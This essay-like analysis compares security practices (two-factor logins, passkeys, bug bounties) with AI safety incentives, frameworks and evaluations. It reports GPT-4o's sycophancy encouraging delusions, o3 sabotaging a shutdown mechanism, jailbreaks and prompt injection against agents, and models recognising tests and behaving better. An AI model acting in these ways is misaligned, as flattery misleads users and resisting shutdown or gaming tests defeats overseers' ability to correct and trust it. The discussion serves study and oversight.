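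About half of the participants' choices were the better option financially, counting the value of their time. People who faced higher risks turned on two-factor authentication more often and also made the better choice more often, although many repeated their first-round choice in the second round. Users seem to respond to risk, though imperfectly. But these participants knew their exact risk, which almost nobody knows for their own email account.

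### When the firm decided instead

In October 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that Google would automatically enrol 150 million accounts in two-factor authentication by the end of the year and require it of people who publish videos on YouTube. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, announced that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%. At Twitter's voluntary adoption rate of 2.6%, a service would need almost 6 billion accounts for 150 million to enrol.

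The 50% figure is less certain than the enrolment. Kim, who was Google's director of account security, seems to be comparing the same users before and after, whereas SC Magazine read it as a comparison with accounts that Google had not enrolled. A general decline in attacks could distort a before-and-after comparison, and the enrolled users may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, one would expect a large fall once a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account.

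A practice can spread without user demand if the firm benefits from it and risks little by imposing it. Google needed no extra revenue from grateful users (D in the adoption rule) because it risked so little by annoying them (R). Changing one's email address is a nuisance, and few people would do it to avoid typing a code. Google also had something to gain, since a provider bears some of the cost when its users lose their accounts. Herley calculated that if 10% of the customers of Wells Fargo, an American bank, needed an employee's help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48m, most of what he thought phishing cost the whole country.

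### Passkeys and the gap between surveys and sign-ins

Passkeys remove most of the effort that Herley worried about. A user signs in with a fingerprint, a face scan or the PIN that unlocks the device, and the device authenticates with a secret key that works only on the genuine site, so there is no password to steal. Passkeys also save users time even if nobody ever attacks them. In 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the technology, collected data from nine large companies and found that signing in took 8.5 seconds on average with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods.

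The FIDO Alliance's 2026 index covered 15 services. At those that measured passkeys' share of successful sign-ins, it was 36%, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*. Dashlane, which sells a password manager, found lower shares among its own users' logins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*. Self-reported use is higher. In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026*, a survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, about half said they used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible.

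| Measure, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Consumers who say they have enabled a passkey on at least some accounts | 75% |
| Consumers who say they use passkeys most of the time or whenever possible | 49% |
| Eligible accounts with a passkey, at services in the index | 42% |
| Successful sign-ins with a passkey, at services in the index | 36% |
| Dashlane users' logins to Google with a passkey | 28% |
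| Dashlane users' logins to Amazon with a passkey | 17% |
| Dashlane users' logins to eBay with a passkey | 8% |

These figures cover different people and services, so the gaps between them are rough. But the figures fall as the measure gets closer to what people actually do. The low figures are also more credible, because both organisations want passkeys to succeed.

A safer login method does not replace older ones by itself, even when it saves time. Biometric Update's *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* attributes Google's first place in Dashlane's ranking to the company making passkeys the default. Few services force users to switch, although LY Corporation has given Yahoo Japan users until spring 2027. A survey that finds strong public support for safer AI deserves at least as much caution as one about passkeys, because respondents give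 up nothing by expressing support.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users mostly neglected the protection that two-factor authentication offered, whereas some users of GPT-4o, for a long time the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, wanted more of the sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate its replies, so that the replies look better without being better.

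On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, partly because of how the company trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, the developer scores them on several measures, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

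Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of its tests for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

Users reacted very differently once everybody had the update. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

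The same person could easily have wanted the flattery and objected to it. A user may enjoy one compliment and give the reply a thumbs-up, but may stop trusting the model after a few days of constant praise. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode also supports the optimists' view in part. Complaints from users and experts led OpenAI to withdraw a harmful change within days, and the company promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It could act so quickly because users could easily spot the model's absurd compliments and show them to others, and because the earlier version was ready to use.

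### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Some of the users who protested the removal of GPT-4o missed its warmth, some had built their work around it, and others resented losing it without notice. They were not asking for the April update, which was long gone, but both users and OpenAI found it hard to separate the model's warmth from its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so those who subscribed to keep it were paying for it, which is better evidence of demand than a complaint.

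OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over the objections of its admirers, although only a small minority of users still chose it by then. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. These are allegations, and OpenAI denied responsibility in the boy's case. A person can use a model during a crisis that the model did not cause.

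Customers' ratings helped produce the sycophancy, and their protests helped bring back the model that OpenAI wanted to replace. This happened even though markets should handle sycophancy relatively well, since it harms customers most directly. Herley's point about averages may explain this, because most people who enjoy an agreeable chatbot come to no serious harm, and each judges it by their own experience. A change that protects a vulnerable minority may just look like a worse product to them.

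D can therefore be negative in the adoption rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot and that 1% of them leave when the developer makes it less flattering. The developer loses $48m a year. If the change also lowers the chance of a $1bn court judgment by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50m, the developer still gains, but only by $2m. The lawsuits may therefore influence such decisions as much as the customers do, and in the opposite direction.

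### What businesses pay for

The preferences of people who use chatbots for companionship are poor evidence of what businesses want. Amodei argues that business customers pay for models that are reliable and easy to control. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the related argument that developers have commercial reasons to control their systems, because poorly controlled systems make poor products.

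This argument gets stronger as businesses let AI agents act for them. A company whose agent deletes its customer records bears the loss itself and will probably look for another supplier. To keep that company as a customer, the developer must train the agent to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and report honestly on what it has done. Much of that training should also make the agent less likely to do something catastrophic. If so, business customers could pay for a good deal of safety research without thinking about catastrophes, much as passkey users get better security while trying to save time.

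Businesses do spend money on security that protects them. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% had introduced passkeys for their staff or were testing or rolling them out. When those using or considering passkeys were asked for their three main reasons, 39% chose stronger protection against phishing and floods of fraudulent login requests, 34% chose faster sign-ins, and 25% chose the cost of resetting passwords. But 57% of the organisations said that most staff still signed in with a password, alone or with a code or a prompt on their phone.

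Services that deal with the public also have a large commercial incentive to offer passkeys, whether or not anyone fears an attack. Almost half of the consumers surveyed said they were likely to abandon a purchase or sign-in if they forgot their password. PayPal's head of identity products said customers who pay with a passkey are more likely to complete the transaction. Four companies in the 2026 index reported saving between about $1m and hundreds of millions of dollars a year on text messages.

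It is harder to tell from purchases whether businesses want safer AI. A company may choose Claude for its reliability, its price or the quality of its code. The best test, though an imperfect one, is how businesses react when a developer changes one safety measure without changing the model, as Anthropic did with its data retention rule. Many businesses resisted the rule, but the banks that helped revise it wanted monitoring for threats to themselves, including misbehaving agents, which gives Amodei's claim some support.

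### Reliability and rare catastrophes

Customers experience unreliability often enough to judge it. In another invented example, a self-employed consultant gives an AI model 10,000 small tasks a year. The model fails at 1% of them, and each failure costs $10 to fix. A model that fails half as often saves the consultant $500 a year, and the improvement is obvious within weeks.

Suppose a safeguard removes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that the model helps to cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Its expected benefit to society is $100m a year. If the world's 8 billion people shared the loss equally, the disaster would cost the consultant $125, so the safeguard is worth about one cent a year to them. They would pay even less than that, because one customer's choice would hardly affect whether the developer kept the safeguard. A rival without it could win the consultant's business by being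 very slightly better at the tasks.

Even an unselfish, well-informed consultant could choose this way. Herley observed that security experts talk about the worst case while users respond to the average one, and that the worst case is 1/p times as bad, where p is the yearly chance of becoming a victim. For phishing, with p at 0.37%, the worst case was about 270 times the average. In the example it is 10,000 times the average, and users have no past disasters from which to estimate p. Participants in an experiment by Redmiles and colleagues chose better when they faced a high risk that they knew exactly, whereas the risk here is low and not known exactly.

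The two kinds of demand overlap most for AI agents, since an agent that ignores its permissions is a nuisance even when little is at stake, and becomes dangerous as the stakes rise. But businesses can only reward good behaviour that they see. A developer that fixes the failures its customers report will improve the agent's everyday work, but it may never hear about a failure that occurs once in a billion tasks, or only when somebody deliberately causes it. Demand is weakest for safeguards against deliberate misuse. Nearly all customers would notice no difference between a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon and one that helps, because they never ask for such help.

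## Bug bounties for software and for AI models

Software companies offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for failures that customers never report. Netscape, an early web browser company, pioneered the practice in 1995. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) explains that a company's own testers are not enough because they are limited in number and expertise, while a public product may face a huge number of attackers who know different techniques. AI developers copied bounties directly from security, so the two versions can be compared step by step.

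### One Chrome report, from proof to payment

On 22 April 2025, a researcher known as Micky reported a flaw in Chrome to Google. Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep malicious pages away from the rest of the computer, and Micky had found a way out of it. The report included a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack. According to Kovacs, in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, it escaped the sandbox and opened the computer's calculator. Opening the calculator is harmless, but an attacker who can do it can also run other commands.

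In *Life of a Security Issue*, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes how it handles such reports. At first only the reporter and a few others can see the report. An engineer confirms that the flaw can be reproduced, checks for duplicates, works out which versions it affects and rates its severity. A developer then writes a fix and a regression test, which is an automatic check that fails if the flaw comes back. Google rated Micky's flaw high severity and released a fix in mid-May.

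A panel decides on payment only after the flaw is fixed, considering how serious it was, how good the report was and whether the researcher suggested a patch. Micky received $250,000, the most Google pays for a sandbox escape. In a message quoted in Security Affairs' *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*, the panel praised a "high quality report with a functional exploit". When a fix reaches the public, the security team gives the flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Chromium normally makes the whole report public fourteen weeks after the fix.

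Almost every step produces something another person can check. The engineer can run the exploit before the fix, and the developer can run it again afterwards. Outsiders can eventually read the report and compare it with the changed code. Rating the severity takes more judgement, but the question of what an attacker could do to Chrome's users is fairly concrete.

### What a software company gets for its money

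Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, looked at three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Each browser's bug bounty programme cost about $190,000 a year and supplied about a quarter of the patched flaws in its security advisories. Finifter and colleagues concluded that this compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. One reason is that the company pays only when someone finds a flaw. Most people who earned a reward had earned just one, and those who found nothing were not paid for their time.

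The number of flaws found is a rough measure of the benefit. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* points out that a report is worth more if an attacker would probably have found the flaw before the company's own experts did. Rewards have also risen a great deal. Micky's reward alone was 43% of what Chrome's programme cost over the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied.

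Higher rewards seem to attract better reports. In July 2024, Google raised the top rewards in its main programme by about 200%. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found that researchers then reported more high-value bugs, because experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets and because skilled newcomers joined. The study comes from Google Research. No other large programme raised its rewards at the time, so some of the extra effort may have been diverted from other companies' programmes.

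The main running cost besides rewards is sorting good reports from bad. Most reports to Google do not reveal a bug, according to Wang and colleagues. In January 2026 the open-source project curl ended its bounty because of a flood of unreliable reports, some written with AI, as Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* recounts. A working proof of concept makes sorting much easier because the reporter has already done part of the work.

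Under the adoption rule, a software bounty has a modest C and very little R. A patch rarely makes the product worse, and the company can usually keep the flaw private until the patch is ready. The company also has its own reasons to want the report, because users may leave a browser that attackers can break into.

### How AI developers took up bounties

In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for safety problems in AI systems and no formal process for reporting them. It recommended that developers try offering bounties for finding bias and safety problems. Twitter ran a bias bounty on its own AI tool in 2021, but *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found that no other company had done the same.

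OpenAI opened a bug bounty for ordinary security flaws in 2023 but excluded the content of its models' replies. TechTarget quoted the programme's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

OpenAI (2026) partly reversed this in March with a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers attacks in which third-party text, such as a web page, takes control of a user's AI agent, as well as other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans. Researchers who find some other route to user harm may be paid case by case if they can also point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a requirement that reflects the earlier objection that such problems lack discrete fixes.

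The public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for those involving biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology programme permanent and doubled the reward. Entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Google's AI bounties have grown quickly from a small base. In 2024 the company received about 150 reports and paid $55,000, and one report in six led to important improvements, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. In 2025 it started a separate programme for AI. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* adds that one live hacking event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. The new programme covers hijacked models, stolen data and rogue behaviour, and has paid $350,000,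 compared with $3.7m for Chrome in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

Anthropic has used cash prizes to test its classifiers, including in the challenge where nobody found a universal jailbreak for an early version. Outside companies run contests too. Gray Swan's, for example, has $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

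OpenAI pays very different amounts for different kinds of flaw. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the public safety programme started with a top reward of $7,500, when the security programme paid up to $100,000. By November 2026 the security maximum was $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In an example Clubic takes from OpenAI's announcement, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577. That is slightly more than the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology.

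Rewards depend partly on how much skill the work takes and on what else a researcher could do with the result, so it would be unfair to read these prices as a ranking of how much OpenAI cares about each danger. Wang and colleagues mention brokers who buy and resell software exploits, sometimes to people who want to use them. Still, the adoption rule predicts this pattern, since a stolen account harms a customer and a biological weapon would mostly harm strangers.

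### Reproducing and rating an AI flaw

A bug report about an AI model starts in much the same way as Micky's. A researcher submits the text that caused the failure, and the developer's staff try it. But the model may behave differently on each run, so OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent through third-party text to work at least half of the time.

Software exploits can be unreliable too. Micky's exploit worked in 70–80% of attempts, and the panel acknowledged that it arguably depended on timing. But an engineer can usually trace an unreliable exploit to particular lines of code and explain why it sometimes fails. Nobody can yet do that for most failures of a large language model, so the success rate is the main evidence.

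A minimum success rate excludes flukes, but also some attacks that matter. If a malicious web page hijacks one in 20 of the agents that read it, and 100,000 agents read it, it hijacks 5,000 of them, even though its success rate is far below a 50% minimum.

Severity is harder to agree on for a jailbreak than for a software bug. It depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the person could have found it with a search engine and whether they could do anything with it. Two biologists might reasonably disagree about all three. The biology programmes avoid this disagreement by fixing the questions in advance, so that a prompt either gets the model to answer all of them or fails. That makes it easy to decide who gets paid, but the result is weaker evidence about dangerous questions that are not on the list.

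### Patching code and retraining a model

Micky's exploit stopped working because a developer changed the code it relied on. A model's developer has no such code to change, but can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The model may learn to refuse the reported prompt but still comply when somebody rewords it, or it may start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

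Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers are stuck in an arms race familiar from security. An attacker finds a trick, the developer trains against it, and many similar tricks remain. In one of their examples, a simple phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. They attribute the problem to language models receiving the developer's instructions and the user's message as a single stream of text, with no strict boundary to show which to obey.

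Williams-King and colleagues compare this with memory errors in software. Programs written in the languages C and C++ can accidentally let attackers write to memory that should be off limits, and then make the computer treat their data as commands. Such errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, despite decades of research into defences. They think the only lasting solutions are to prove mathematically that the code is correct, which is very laborious, or to use a language that rules the errors out. They want AI developers to make a similar change and build models for safety from the start instead of adding it at the end.

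This history also supports a defense of AI bounties, because software bounties spread even though software patches are incomplete too. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines in an average professional program, so a company that fixes one reported flaw probably has many left. Each fix still closes a route that an attacker might have used. A partial repair is worth paying for if it makes attacks slower or rarer, as long as the developer doesn't mistake it for a complete one.

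Their jailbreak examples also mostly date from 2024 or earlier, and misuse safeguards have improved since then. When Anthropic learned of ways around its first classifiers, it redesigned them instead of only training against the individual prompts. Too few attacks succeeded to prove how much the redesign helped, but paying people to attack the classifiers let Anthropic measure this in a way that ordinary use could not have.

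### How many retests are enough?

Developers can run a kind of regression test on a model by repeating the reported prompt. If the model originally failed in a proportion *p* of runs and the fix changed nothing, the chance that *n* new runs all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For Micky's exploit, with *p* at about 75%, three clean runs would bring that chance below 5%. Rarer failures need many more. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, a developer would need 42 clean runs. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, the developer would need about 30,000, which is affordable for a short question but expensive for an agent that works for hours.

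All of these runs test the same prompt. Thirty thousand good replies to one wording are little evidence of how the model will respond to the next wording an attacker tries, so the developer also has to test variations, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### Disclosure and the cost of acting on a report

A software flaw in a shared component can affect many companies, and a single public entry in the CVE catalogue can alert everyone who uses that component. AI models from different developers also share flaws, and Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on a wide range of models. But a researcher who has signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn Google or Anthropic.

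Developers have good reasons for the secrecy, since anyone who read a working biological jailbreak could use it, and there may never be a complete fix that makes it safe to publish. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer repaired the flaw, as they can with Chrome after 14 weeks. Secrecy is particularly awkward for a weakest-link problem, because a fix at one company leaves the same attack open at another. Developers could warn each other in confidence, and a contest that covers several companies' models can at least show which of them share a weakness.

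Acting on a bug report about an AI model may cost a developer far more than the reward. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* notes that a report could show that a company needs to rebuild a model from new data or withdraw it, which might conflict with its economic interests. An advocate's essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, suggests that a serious enough report might lead a developer to halt deployment temporarily. For a hypothetical model that earns $10bn a year, a week's halt would cost about $192m in revenue, nearly 4,000 times the $50,000 reward. A developer can therefore copy software's bounties cheaply and still have strong reasons not to act on the reports.

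### Would a bounty pay for evidence of misaligned goals?

A model has misaligned goals if it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. OpenAI's safety programme could reward somebody who caught an agent acting on such a goal, because it covers harmful actions by agents. But OpenAI asks researchers to show "plausible and material harm", whatever the cause. A researcher with good evidence of a hidden goal that had not yet led to harm would have no clear claim to a reward.

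Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a bounty for examples of misalignment in August and September 2025. Entrants submitted a prompt and a self-contained computer environment so that Palisade could run an agent based on o3 in the same conditions. A language model screened the records for real misalignment, and people chose the winners. Nine of the 295 submissions won prizes of between $250 and $1,000, for a total of $3,750.

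Palisade's criteria were quite different from Google's. Turtayev and colleagues wanted the misbehaviour to arise without contrived prompts and to cause real harm, but they also wanted examples that were easy to explain and likely to go viral, because they aimed to raise public awareness. Palisade could not repair the model because it had not made it, so the procedure stopped at roughly the point where Chromium would assign the report to a developer.

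The winning entries show that a model can misbehave in a particular situation, but they are weaker evidence about its goals. Entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria. Palisade did not test how different wording changed the results, though it published the submissions so that others could.

Stronger proof would need a set of experiments showing that the behaviour persists without suggestive wording, appears in otherwise dissimilar tasks where the same hidden goal would explain it, and becomes less common when it no longer serves that goal. Without such results, the model may have misunderstood its instructions or followed a fictional scenario in the prompt. Even with such results, the evidence would be statistical, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently outside them.

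Retesting would be least informative here. A developer could train the model on the reported situations until it behaved well in all of them, and the model would then pass the original tests whether the training had removed the goal or only taught the model not to act on it in those situations.

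## Why outsiders struggle to check AI safety frameworks and evaluations

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Since 2023, the largest developers have published their rules for that decision in safety frameworks. These set out the safeguards a model needs once it has a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Frameworks are the best evidence for a race to the top in AI, because one developer wrote the first and its main rivals then wrote their own.

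### How the frameworks spread

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That February, Meta published its framework, after the 17-month delay that Adler criticised, and METR listed one from xAI.

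METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments and that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

These dates give Amodei's account some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, before anyone at a summit asked them to. The burst of frameworks in February 2025 looks more like companies meeting a deadline. Meta had seen three rivals publish by May 2024 but waited until the month of the Paris summit.

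Governments have since made the practice closer to a requirement. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Developers can also show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a framework.

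The adoption rule suggests why frameworks spread more easily than many safeguards would. Writing a policy costs little compared with training a model, so C is low. Competitive loss, R, is close to zero until the policy makes the developer delay or weaken a product. A developer can therefore copy the document long before it faces the expense and competitive loss of following it.

### What the frameworks require

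In December 2025, METR checked which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. The table shows some of the results for five large developers, along with the date of each developer's first framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 |
| Covers biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
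| Covers AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aims to test a model's full capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| States when or how often to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries record whether an element was present, but two developers can mean different things by the same element. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If several companies' models could already give the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique, but OpenAI would still count all of that help because its baseline stays at 2021. One company could therefore require strict safeguards for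 a model when the other would not.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

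That last comparison is a fairly direct measure of diffusion. If every company had adopted the best commitments, each would have scored 54%. The gap was widest for governance, which covers matters like who makes decisions and who audits them, even though steps such as appointing a risk officer require no scientific breakthrough. The best governance commitments added up to 75%, but the median score was 20%.

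The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Some of the grading was subjective, and it held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. But the wording they found is a problem however the frameworks are scored. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly ever show that a company had broken its promise.

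Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In return, it promises more disclosure, including a risk report on its models every three to six months.

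Anthropic says it plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A rival could copy nearly all of the structure of Anthropic's policy, including the risk reports and the responsible officer, without having a classifier close to that standard.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a website's encryption from outside within seconds. A customer can send prompts to an AI model and read the replies, but this reveals little about whether the developer follows its framework. The customer can't see the training data, the models the company uses only internally, or the test results it left out. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic told prospective investors that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing during a sample week in July. A reader of the prospectus can't tell which work the company counted as safety or whether that week was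 typical.

Some developers publish no safety test results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its report did not mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders could not know. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but its weights were public, so DeepSeek could not have recalled it if that judgement was wrong.

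A developer that does publish may withhold some of the evidence, often for good reason, since details of a safeguard can help attackers and details of training can help competitors. METR has therefore reviewed some of Anthropic's reports with access to nonpublic material. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a review of an earlier report, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

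METR tried something broader in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' unedited reasoning. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can't tell from a redaction's length how much it matters.

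Giving evaluators access also creates a risk, because every evaluator who holds a company's secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even an evaluator with full access will struggle to show that a model can't do a dangerous task. One success is enough to show that it can, but if the model fails a hundred times, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

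For this reason, seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. But an evaluator cannot rule out that someone will later find a better way to do this, and a model's users may collectively spend far more time on it than its testers did. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that some capabilities could emerge during training and remain undiscovered until after release.

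Statistics help more with how often a model misbehaves than with what it is able to do, but only up to a point. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs, the formula for retesting a repaired model, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives a rough upper limit for its failure rate. Setting it to 5% yields:

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand test runs without a failure make a failure rate above 0.3% unlikely. But if customers give the model 10 million similar tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would still produce almost 30,000 failures daily. More runs without a failure would lower the limit but never bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

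### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its work with OpenAI has also shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

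A simple model shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *f* of ordinary tasks, recognises a proportion *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The failure rate that evaluators observe is

observed rate = (1 − r) × f

With *f* at 1% and *r* at 20.6%, they would observe 0.79%, which is slightly too low. With *r* at 95%, they would observe 0.05% and think the model is twenty times safer than it is. An *r* of 20.6% would therefore be manageable if it stayed there, but it rose about tenfold in a single training run.

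Models may also recognise tests for the most serious behaviour most often, and an average would hide this. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer has to stage an opportunity for sabotage, which probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they would still need to know how often the model recognises them.

The reasoning a model writes while it works through a problem can reveal that it suspects a test. Developers also monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in ordinary use. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less useful for monitoring. That weakens both a safeguard against misbehaviour and a way to measure test awareness. A model that stopped writing down its suspicions would appear less aware of tests even if nothing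 else about it had changed.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that models' potential awareness of testing is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone would be modest evidence. But in its framework, Anthropic also gives the growing ability of AI to "detect and manipulate testing" as a reason it can't guarantee that it will meet its own standard on misaligned models.

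### Evaluators inside Anthropic

To address the lack of access, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer permanently admit a team of embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

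Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but says it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

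Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The result is much better for the public than a report that a company can edit without disclosing the changes.

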